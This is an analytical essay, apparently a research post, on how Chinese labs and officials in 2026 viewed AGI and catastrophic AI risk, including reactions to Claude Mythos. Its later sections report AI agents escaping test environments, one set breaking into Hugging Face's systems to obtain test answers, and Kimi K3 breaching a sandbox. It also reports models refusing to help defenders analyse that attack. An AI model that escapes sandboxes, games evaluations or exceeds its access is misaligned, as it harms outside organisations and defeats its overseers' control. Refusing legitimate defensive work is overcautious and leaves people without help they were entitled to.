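Chorzempa disagrees about the companies. He told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, both name AGI as a goal, and that other Chinese labs discuss recursive self-improvement on calls with investors.

The most detailed evidence is a purported transcript of a roughly four-hour online meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors in May 2026, which leaked and spread across the Chinese internet in July. The transcript is probably genuine in substance, although Liang has not confirmed it and Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the meeting. The South China Morning Post had already reported in June that Liang repeatedly told investors at an online meeting that he remained committed to AGI. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that DeepSeek paused a later funding round partly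 because he was frustrated by reports of his comments, though false reports could have frustrated him too.

In a translation by the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang says DeepSeek is now quite certain that it needs AI to help build AGI. Its next model is meant first to help DeepSeek's own researchers develop the following version faster. He thinks today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He admits that nobody has found a method that works, but thinks general intelligence will follow easily once somebody does.

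An investor asked whether this meant AGI would arrive without a critical point. Liang agreed, but said that progress may become "non-linear" as AI accelerates AI research. This is close to the American idea of recursive self-improvement, but without a sudden jump. He also saw no ceiling to what larger language models could do. If Liang is right, there may be no day on which officials can see that AGI has arrived, which is a problem for the threshold view.

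Liang's commitment to AGI looks sincere, since he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the funding round that closed in June. But he also told investors that selling access to existing models could support a listed company if progress stopped, so the investment wasn't purely a bet on AGI. Nor does his commitment mean he expects AGI soon. In earlier remarks quoted by The Asia Business Daily, he said it might take two, five or ten years but would happen within our lifetime.

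ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a close reading of the leaked minutes, found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. DeepSeek's early mission statement did not mention safety either, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang already believes in AGI and, as far as these sources show, is mainly eager to build it, so he may be the best counterexample to the idea that Chinese elites will worry about AGI once they believe in it.

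Other companies are pursuing similar plans. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Qian points out that neither MiniMax nor the institute used the term "recursive self-improvement". She doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. But an analyst who searches Chinese announcements for American terms will miss some of the relevant work.

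There are also reasons to discount what founders say. Zhipu's chief executive gave one of his fullest descriptions of AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* reports that the term has become such a business buzzword that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar", whose joke is that it is all about bubbles. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that China focuses on using AI for practical development problems.

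Some researchers at leading companies also doubt that China will get ahead. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the AGI-Next summit in Beijing that a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years (The Decoder, *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*). Someone who holds this view could still expect American companies to build AGI soon.

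Founders and engineers may also have different fears from Amodei's. In September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, wrote a blog post that went viral in China (partly translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu expected AI to match him at his speciality, writing highly optimised low-level code, within six months to a year. He worried most that a few companies, above all Anthropic, would control the best AI while everyone else made do with weaker systems. He therefore wants to develop powerful AI quickly and release it openly. A person can expect superhuman AI, fear it, and still conclude that his company should go faster.

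jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This fits the modest sense in which Chinese laboratories tend to use the term AGI.

### AGI with a body

Qian finds that many Chinese researchers expect human-level AI to come from machines that learn in the physical world. American laboratories concentrate on software that writes better software. The Chinese idea, as Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng describes it, has three steps:

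1. Researchers build a "brain" that handles language, images and other inputs. It includes a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change when the system acts.
2. They connect it to a robot, which gives it a way to act on real objects.
3. The results of each action become training signals. The system learns from them, acts again and keeps improving.

The argument for giving AI a physical body is that text contains only what people have already expressed. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says that AI cannot complete a loop of self-improvement with static data alone, however much there is. Wang Zhongyuan, who directs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), regards interaction with people in the physical world as the key ability for AGI. Robots also provide richer feedback than simulations do, but it takes longer to collect, so Qian expects the Chinese loop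 to close far more slowly than the one American companies describe.

The theory also suits China's circumstances, just as the American theory suits companies with plenty of chips. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips but have strong manufacturing and many places to deploy robots. Qian thinks the shortage of computing power, the state's interest in applications and sincere belief in the theory have probably developed together.

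Not everyone in China accepts this view. Liang called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, according to ChinaTalk, and expects self-improving AI to solve robotics later. Andrew Yao thinks physical interaction is crucial but that large models will remain the foundation. Zhipu itself treats coding agents as central.

The embodied view makes it hard to separate the pursuit of AGI from ordinary industrial policy. CSET describes developers in Wuhan who think data from the whole range of human activity will help AGI emerge, and that each use of the system improves it. On that theory, putting AI into factories and hospitals is a way to build AGI. Analysts who cite the AI+ plan as proof that Beijing doesn't care about AGI therefore need to show that officials see deploying AI as an alternative to pursuing AGI.

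### What would count as evidence of AGI in Beijing?

The answer depends heavily on whose definition of AGI officials use. The last column below is inferred from how each person describes AGI.

| Person | Idea of AGI | What would probably count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in 2025 | Machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world | Robots that cope with unfamiliar places and people |
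| Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China | The last of three stages: AI learns from people, then from virtual worlds, then from the physical world | Robots that keep learning from ordinary work |
| Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI | AI that perceives the world like a human and can do anything a human can, much faster | Human-level performance across physical and mental tasks |
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | AI that learns continually and helps build its successor | A model that develops the next version with little human help |

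In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. If Sheehan is right that China's leaders don't connect such results to AGI, these probably didn't change their views much, and their advisers' definitions of AGI could encourage them to dismiss the results. Zheng thinks AGI must do more than process data, so a proof would be impressive but not very relevant to him. It would mean more to Liang, who cited an unprecedented move by AlphaGo as a sign that AI can go beyond human knowledge.

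Sheehan's comment is a specialist's general impression, not a record of what any official thought of a particular proof. He made it in September, before some of the year's most important results. Beijing plausibly did not treat AI's mathematical results as evidence of AGI, but this isn't established.

A security incident might change Chinese policy sooner than evidence of AGI would. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks only a major incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. She expects that Beijing would then probably close itself off, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and share little of what it had learned.

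The embodied definition could also delay China's response. An AI system may be able to break into networks or automate research well before any robot can run a household. If officials wait for such robots before they recognise AGI, they will recognise it only after the most dangerous software exists. People who hold the threshold view usually assume that Beijing would recognise AGI at about the same time as Washington, and the embodied definition gives some reason to doubt this.

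### The scientists who warn

Several senior Chinese scientists have talked about catastrophic risk for years. Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who argued in the *People's Daily* for slowing down slightly, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He said this was partly because people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades. He has also said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. These warnings all appear in MIRI's memo.

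Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three others in more detail.

Huang Tiejun wrote in 2015 that machines might surpass the human brain and improve themselves. He was hopeful but admitted that people might meet "angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He later argued that it was better to strengthen defences than to weaken AI, but did not say that he had changed his mind about the pause. His forecasts for AGI have stayed at around 2045, so a leader who listened to him could take the danger seriously and still think there were nearly 20 years to prepare.

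Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, along a 45-degree line on a graph. The lab does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is less impressed by his plan for trustworthy AGI, which lists promising areas of research but doesn't explain how they would keep a human-level system safe.

In 2022 Zhang Bo said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks were hard to control, and his main example of harm was fraud using deepfakes. He has also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which Logogram thinks means something like independent goals and strategic planning. Zhang is chief scientist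 at a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. But his argument about control does not depend on a belief in AGI, so a government that accepted it would have no reason to wait for AGI before acting.

These scientists differ in their access to power. Zhou runs a state-backed laboratory and chairs the AI safety working group at TC260. Yao and Zeng are among the leaders of CnAISDA, the safety association that began without its own staff or budget. Huang chairs BAAI, an important state-backed laboratory, but Logogram observes that the lab has produced little safety research.

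Zheng Nanning is the clearest case of a scientist with direct access to China's leaders, and he is better known for his ideas about AGI than for warnings. He lectured at the Politburo session, offered policy recommendations and joined a discussion, according to the official account reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, but the account doesn't include what he recommended. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's language on multimodal AI, agents and robots closely follows how scientists had described the path to AGI. So there is some evidence that scientists influence how leaders think about building AGI, but less evidence that their warnings have persuaded leaders to pay for safety.

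### Culture, politics or money?

A New York Times report of September 2026 gave several explanations for why many people in China find talk of an AI catastrophe unconvincing. One, in Minval Politika's summary, is that the Western story of a creation that turns on its maker, as in *Frankenstein*, seems foreign to Chinese researchers. A safety specialist at Concordia AI said Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity, so people see technology as a companion that comes from nature.

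The political explanation begins with the state's confidence in its own power, which NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* connects to the Party's control of the internet and its pandemic lockdowns. The podcast host Nathan Labenz heard a related argument about open-weight models on a trip to China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he says officials and researchers seem to think they could remove a dangerous model from circulation by pressuring cloud companies, delisting the model and finding hidden computers by their electricity use. Labenz thinks this might work inside China but says no other government could do the same.

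Many people in the Chinese technology industry also suspect that American warnings are "fear marketing" meant to hold back competitors. State media drew on the same suspicion when they rejected Amodei's slowdown proposal. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) suggests that general cynicism about other people's motives and a sense of national insecurity make such warnings harder to communicate. He describes these ideas as intuitions and anecdotes, and he left China at age four.

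Critics find the cultural explanation much too broad. Logogram points out that Chinese researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and that many younger ones follow the debate on international platforms. In afraw's *Topology of "China AI"*, an AI engineer at one of China's largest technology companies spends part of his day arguing on LessWrong, a forum central to the Western debate about AI risk. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle is material. It describes ambitious people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but there were very few jobs.

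The critics have the better case, because Chinese philosophy did not stop Zeng Yi from warning of extinction and can't explain why Xi's language changed within a few years. Confidence in state power is a more convincing explanation, and a failed shutdown would test that confidence.

### Surveys and the limits of the evidence

Nobody can survey the Politburo, and quotations from prominent people can't show how common their views are among the thousands of Chinese researchers who never give interviews. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, though not specifically Chinese ones. Many knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were the least worried. If this holds in China, some scepticism there may reflect a lack of exposure to these ideas. A Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the New York Times report said his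 field often ignores such discussions. But the causation could go the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

Wording would also be a problem in any Chinese survey, because one person might take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean a versatile chatbot and another might take it to mean a machine that can replace every worker. To get useful answers, researchers would need to describe the abilities in question, ask when respondents expect them to arrive, and ask separately whether people could control such a system.

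Chinese papers on AI safety rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database, which Labenz cites. This is a rough indication of professional interest, because researchers write papers for career reasons as well as from conviction. One professor who has published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that his colleagues don't compare estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and asked whether Americans really do that.

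Selection bias affects nearly all of this evidence. Logogram chose scientists among the most vocal about safety. Labenz met people willing to talk to an American podcaster and kept them anonymous, so readers can't check how senior they were. Founders speak most freely about AGI when they want investors' money, which probably makes the companies look more committed to it than they are.

Censorship probably hides some of what Chinese writers think about the rivalry with the United States. Foreign readers may therefore underestimate how much Chinese officials think about AGI as a source of national power, since Chinese writers have the most reason to be careful on that subject. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that a mainstream Chinese account of the AI 2027 scenario left out the race to superintelligence entirely, though it cautions against generalizing from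 one case. The professor whom Labenz interviewed had not read AI 2027 and called it "too political". Warnings of extinction seem to be less sensitive. Cowhig (2026) reproduces on his translation blog a Global Times report from September about Anthropic researchers who said that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

Statements to foreigners need a different kind of caution. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition in AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, but he was speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos and promoting a larger role for the United Nations. Zeng Yi also gave his warning of extinction to a foreign audience, at the UN. However, most of the statements Logogram collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and often from events with only Chinese people in the room. Xi likewise made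 his remark about a double-edged sword to Chinese scientists, nine days before he spoke to an international audience in Shanghai.

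## How Beijing reacted to Claude Mythos and the AI escapes of 2026

The events of April to September 2026 are the closest thing to a test of the pressure view. An American company announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and withheld it from China. Over the summer, several American models escaped their test environments and got into real organisations' systems. If foreign events change how Beijing treats catastrophic AI risk, these should have.

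These events are an ambiguous test, because they could make a Chinese official fear either an American weapon or an AI that nobody can control. Only the first fear would ease once China had an equally good model.

### Mythos and the first Chinese reactions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the company said some of the model's cyber abilities came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Working alone, the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. It had also escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet.

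Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave a limited version to a group of partners for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, but no Chinese companies.

The announcement gave Chinese readers grounds for both fears, but the commentators whom ChinaTalk translated said little about the escape. They wrote about the business model, the danger from hackers and China's exclusion:

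- A writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended Anthropic's caution. He argued that disclosing the threat would push people to build defences, while releasing the model could set off a catastrophe.
- Founder Park, a sister publication, joked that selling protection from Mythos could be as profitable as selling the model. It also warned that companies with weaker models would struggle to catch up once the best ones were no longer on sale.
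- An anonymous security researcher told the outlet X.PIN that the model mattered less as a better tool for hackers than as a way for people with no skill to become hackers. He thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

Few of these commentators doubted Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. The slowdown proposal in September drew accusations of "fear marketing", but Chinese technology writers could distrust an American who asked everyone to slow down and still believe that an American model was dangerous.

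Analysts at the China office of IDC, a market research firm, were the most worried about national security. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Glasswing's partners could learn about a flaw and fix it, while Chinese companies would have to find it themselves and would stay exposed for longer. IDC also expected attacks by foreign states and criminals to become more efficient as abilities like Mythos's spread.

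This argument gives China a reason to worry even if no American attacks it. The argument is somewhat overstated, since fixes for open-source software are normally public and Chinese companies can install them too. But it holds between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a fix, and for undisclosed flaws.

### The refused request and the June order

A think tank with ties to Beijing reportedly asked to evaluate Mythos Preview for AI safety research, and Anthropic refused, citing export controls and its own safety policy, according to Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026). Nihon Wire was republishing a Japanese report based on unnamed sources, so the details may be wrong. The refusal is plausible, though, because Anthropic has long opposed giving the Chinese government access to its models.

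Whatever the think tank's motives were, exclusion makes it harder to persuade Beijing to take the danger seriously. Chinese experts who can't test a model have to rely on what its American maker tells them, and many of them think the maker has commercial and political reasons to exaggerate.

In June, Li Yan, a foreign policy specialist at the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, described the limited release of Mythos as an exclusive club meant to preserve American leadership (Li 2026, *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*). Li concluded that China urgently needed technology of its own and that the episode was an opportunity to show the strengths of its political system. Li also said that American companies had too much control over where the technology was going, but the risk that a model might act against its operators played no part in the argument.

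Eight days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department went further than Anthropic had and ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff. The company could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

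The order is useful evidence because it added pressure while revealing little about what AI could do. It changed almost nothing for users in China, where Anthropic did not offer its models. It could still have persuaded sceptics, because companies don't normally switch off their best products for marketing. Fudan's Yao Xu and Guo Borui instead argued that Anthropic's safety proposals served its commercial interests and its wish to please the Trump administration, and that the order showed how a company that ties itself to a state can suffer for it.

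Anthropic said the US government was worried about a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the ability in question was widely available in other companies' models. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the danger was small and that Washington was mainly asserting control.

Four days after the order, the People's Daily published an essay calling AI a key variable in national security. The essay may have been a response to the order, but the newspaper regularly runs such essays and may have had this one ready for weeks.

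By August some officials were voicing anxiety in private. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays Bloomberg's findings that they feared and resented Mythos, and adds that they were preparing ways to retaliate if Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies. The options included sanctions and a blacklist of American AI firms, though a penalty would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does not do business in China. All the preparations the article describes were aimed at the United States, and none dealt with what a Chinese model might do.

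### The escapes

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to 星岛头条's *AI失控* (2026), a Hong Kong report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, which measured how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them. Staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it.

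Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was a brief loss of control in the ordinary sense. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal that people had given them rather than seeking power for its own sake, the scenario the Chinese frameworks of 2024 and 2025 had imagined.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models refused to help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Chinese officials could therefore cite the incident as proof both that American companies were losing control of their models and that the world needed open Chinese ones.

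Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents over the following weeks. In August the American company Frontier Security said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had similarly got past the limits of a test environment developed by the UK AI Security Institute and reached information outside it. The researchers warned that malicious users could exploit the model because anyone can obtain it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions.

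The Kimi case was less serious than the one at Hugging Face, because nobody reported that the model had broken into another organisation. It is still more revealing for this question, because no American threat was involved and Chinese regulators could act against the developer. An official who feared the technology itself would have had strong reason to mention it.

### Wang Lihong's warning

On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, described five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* gives them as follows:

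1. AI has technical weaknesses that are hard to remove, such as opaque algorithms and biased data.
2. Frontier models can find software flaws in ways that upset the usual logic of cyber defence, and developers may lose control of them.
3. AI agents such as OpenClaw have broad access to people's computers, and attackers can turn them into accomplices.
4. People can misuse AI to spread false information or to do unethical research in biology and genetics, and AI reduces demand for some kinds of labour.
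5. Some countries practise "technological hegemony" through export controls, misleading tests of other countries' models and the promotion of their own values.

Wang's second risk combines the two fears. She began with what the models can do to other people's networks, then cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which frontier models bypassed their test environments and entered real systems without permission. The Standard reports that she called for particular vigilance about this.

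That makes her statement the best evidence that the American escapes affected official thinking. She mentioned them herself six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and treated them as failures of control, not as American attacks.

Wang did not name Kimi K3. Her description of models that entered outside production systems fits the American incidents better, so the omission may mean little. But in her fifth risk, she accused other countries of using misleading tests to discredit their rivals' AI. Officials could use the same accusation to dismiss an unwelcome report about a Chinese model, and the report on Kimi K3 had come from an American company.

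### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin's essay appeared on 13 September on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. He names Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English, as Stan (2026) points out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. The table gives his full list, drawn mainly from HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* and a report by the Hong Kong news service etnet.

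| Risk, in Chen's order | What worries him | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattack | Models that make it faster and cheaper to find flaws and write malware | Countries and organisations that have such models |
| Espionage and leaks | Mass collection of secrets, and Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
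| Monopoly | Blacklists, technology controls and closed-source systems that hold other countries back | The United States, which he doesn't name |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | The technology itself and outdated laws |
| Military affairs | AI's move from a supporting role to a key one, with the US-Israeli conflict with Iran as his example | Rival armed forces |

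None of the six risks is an AI system escaping human control. The fifth comes closest, but it concerns bad decisions in public administration. Four of the others concern what foreign governments or hostile people might do with AI, and careless Chinese users share the blame for the espionage risk.

Even on cyberattacks, Chen described what the models could do, not an attack that had happened. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Governments outside China shared his concern. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had already warned in June that frontier models could change cyber conflict within months.

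Chen's proposals suit a country worried about foreign power. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he wanted stronger Party leadership, a platform for monitoring AI safety, better early warning, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. He also wanted more data centres and more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI. The monitoring platform might help catch a runaway system, although more chips would also help China build such a system.

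Amodei published his slowdown proposal a day before Chen's essay appeared, but Chen had almost certainly finished writing by then, so the essay was not a reply. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign of coordination between the two, and Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down. According to etnet, the essay also ran in the journal's eighth issue of 2026. If that was the August issue, Chen wrote about Mythos closer to four months than five after its announcement, and he may have finished before anyone reported on Kimi K3.

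### Fear of a weapon and fear of an escape

The main Chinese statements from these months divide quite clearly between the two fears.

| Speaker | Main fear | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's analysts, April | Exclusion and attack | Chinese defensive tools |
| Li Yan, June | American monopoly | Chinese technology and wider international governance |
| Zhong Yan, on the *Qiushi* website, July | Escape | Guardrails before deployment |
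| Officials cited by Bloomberg, August | An American weapon | Access, and ways to retaliate |
| Wang Lihong, 1 September | Both | Vigilance about models that leave their test environments |
| Chen Yixin, 13 September | A weapon in foreign hands | Monitoring, early warning and Chinese technology |
| Guo Jiakun, 15 September | Escape and misuse, in general terms | Better safeguards and a global framework under the UN |

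The officials' jobs explain much of the pattern. Chen, who runs an intelligence service, talked about enemies, while Wang, who works for the regulator that would have to deal with a misbehaving Chinese model, talked about misbehaving models. We can't tell from either statement which fear is stronger among the leaders they both serve. Still, the most senior of these officials said the least about escape, and foreign journalists cite his essay most often as evidence that Mythos alarmed Beijing.

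The essay is therefore poor evidence that Mythos made China take *catastrophic* risk more seriously, because Chen would presumably be much less worried about Mythos if his own ministry had it. His warning does cover the first steps towards a cyberattack that shuts down power and hospitals across China, which would be a catastrophe.

Biological weapons received less attention than either. In March, a month before Mythos, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a report on how terrorists and criminals could misuse advanced AI. The report followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and another foreign organisation, and included a chapter on whether China and the United States could contain the danger together. But in September, Wang treated AI's effect on biology mainly as a problem of research ethics. A reporter asked Guo how China assessed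 the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Yicai printed his reply, which covered misuse and loss of control but did not mention biology.

This fits the pressure view, since the foreign events of 2026 involved computer networks. The domestic-interest view can also explain it, since cyberattacks and fraud already hurt China while an AI-designed pathogen remains hypothetical.

### Before and after April

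Official texts had described loss of control well before Mythos, but after April more senior people spoke about AI risk, including a regulator, a minister and Xi. They also began to refer to actual events, and they named American models or alluded to American incidents.

The order of events helps separate the effects of Mythos and the escapes. Xi called AI a double-edged sword on 8 July and spoke of loss of control on 17 July. OpenAI didn't disclose the Hugging Face incident until 21 July, so it cannot have influenced either remark. Mythos could have, since Anthropic had announced it three months earlier. Wang's warning, however, depends on the escapes. The American events probably had some effect on what officials said, but other developments could have produced much of the same change.

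OpenClaw, the agent tool officials had warned users about, spread in China early in the year, and Wang discussed it at greater length than the escapes. The CAC and two other agencies issued their policy on agents in May, only about a month after Mythos appeared, which is very little time for three agencies to agree on anything new. OpenClaw is a more likely cause, and the danger it posed was already inside China.

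Chinese models were also improving. If Lu is right that officials speak more seriously about safety as Chinese models approach the frontier, they would have done so in the summer of Kimi K3 even without Mythos. According to Martin, Anthropic reported just before Chen's essay appeared that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product, and that two of the group's members seemed to be undergraduates at a university in Hunan. China's exclusion from American models is evidently incomplete, so Beijing also has to worry about what its own students can do with them.

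Scheduled events explain some of the rush in September. 界面's *中央网信办* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows that Wang was speaking at the press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week, so she would have listed risks that month anyway. The week did not focus especially on catastrophic risks. Xinhua reported that safe and controllable AI was one of its main themes, and described crowds queuing to try China Mobile's assistant for spotting deepfake fraud. Officials also had a reason to discuss AI risk before Xi's trip to Washington later in the month.

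Foreign attention makes the change look bigger than it was. Reporters in several countries wrote about Chen's essay within two days because it appeared during the American argument over slowing AI development. Rao (2026) covered both stories under one headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chinese officials had already published frightening passages about AI in 2024 and 2025, when far fewer foreigners were looking for them.

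None of these explanations rules out American influence. Chen chose Mythos as the sign of a new phase, though he could have written about AI and cyberattacks without it. TC260 had warned about loss of control in the abstract, but Wang had real incidents to cite. American events probably gave officials better examples and made them speak sooner, but their subjects and proposed remedies seem to have come mostly from existing Chinese concerns. This is close to what the gradual build-up view predicts.

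The warnings also count against a strict threshold view, as the earlier official documents do, but they are still only words.

### The cryptography announcement

Beijing faced a similar situation again in December. On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

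As with Mythos, an American company had a dangerous capability, and Washington knew the details while China did not. If the year's events had changed Beijing's attitude, its reaction should have differed from its reaction in April.

The reaction was certainly faster. Xinhua reported the American warning on 3 December, and the state broadcaster CCTV covered AI and cryptography the next day. But no Chinese ministry appears to have issued a formal response by 7 December, so state media coverage is the closest available guide to the official view.

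CCTV told viewers that current systems were still safe and that they need not panic. According to the technology site IT之家, however, its report was about a separate set of papers, which Anthropic published on 30 November and which describe a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods. A Tsinghua researcher said on the programme that the attack would require a large quantum computer that nobody has built. He added that it exposed a weakness in the mathematical structure behind the main American standards. CCTV then covered China's own search for new algorithms, in which 119 candidates had reached public review by September, and a Tsinghua design that avoids that structure.

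On 7 December, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily gave the undisclosed weaknesses more attention. Its reporter noticed that the American agencies had written "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. He inferred that more than one company had found something, and that the unpublished findings were probably more dangerous than those in Anthropic's papers. He was right about the first point, which OpenAI and Anthropic had by then confirmed. The newspaper was using the wording of an American press release to work out how exposed China might be, the position IDC's analysts had feared in April.

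Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert* drew the same lesson that Li Yan had drawn from Mythos. It argued that if only a few foreign models can find such flaws, foreigners effectively decide when China can defend itself. One participant in the discussion called this a new technological chokepoint. The expert in the title, Chen Libo of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was more measured. Speaking at an event held by MiniMax, which sells Chinese models, he compared the findings to cracks in a wall that would not fall soon, and admitted that Chinese models were still behind at finding bugs in mature software.

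AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report, dated 30 November, in which researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect information from future computers. So American models are no longer the only ones that can help find such flaws, and a Chinese laboratory could soon have to decide, as Anthropic did in April, whom to trust with that ability. The experts in these state media reports did not discuss that decision, but wanted China to have better models and stronger cryptography.

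## What China has required and what its AI companies have done

Before a Chinese company offers a new AI model to the public, it usually has to register the model with the government and pass tests. This is the strictest safety requirement Chinese developers face, and it does very little about catastrophic risk. Measures that address catastrophic risk more directly were mostly guidance or drafts as of early December 2026.

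| Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 | Main risks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration, 2023 | Binding | In force | Political content, harm to users | Tests before public release |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May | Policy guidance | In effect | Privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, agents out of control | No penalties of their own |
| Safety standard for agents, July | Mandatory once final | In drafting | Leaks, excess permissions, misuse of tools, departures from the user's intent | None yet |
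| Limits on foreign access to top models, July | None | Press reports of discussions | Foreign use of China's best models | None |
| Additions to the export catalogue, October | Binding once final | Draft, consultation closed | Cyberattack, loss of valuable technology | None yet |
| Registration of technology exports, October | Binding | In force | The same | Exporters must report before they export |
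| Notice on devices with built-in agents, November | Binding on device makers | Issued | Fraud, data security, excess permissions | Tests before devices go on the network |

### Registration and testing

Model registration grew out of the 2021 registry for recommendation algorithms. A developer first tests its own model with a large bank of questions, then submits the model to the authorities. The rules cover services that could shape public opinion. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the evaluations required by the 2023 rules focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content.

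A model could therefore give the Party's preferred answer to every question about Taiwan and still be very good at hacking into banks. In July 2026 a ChinaTalk writer observed that the government does not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities.

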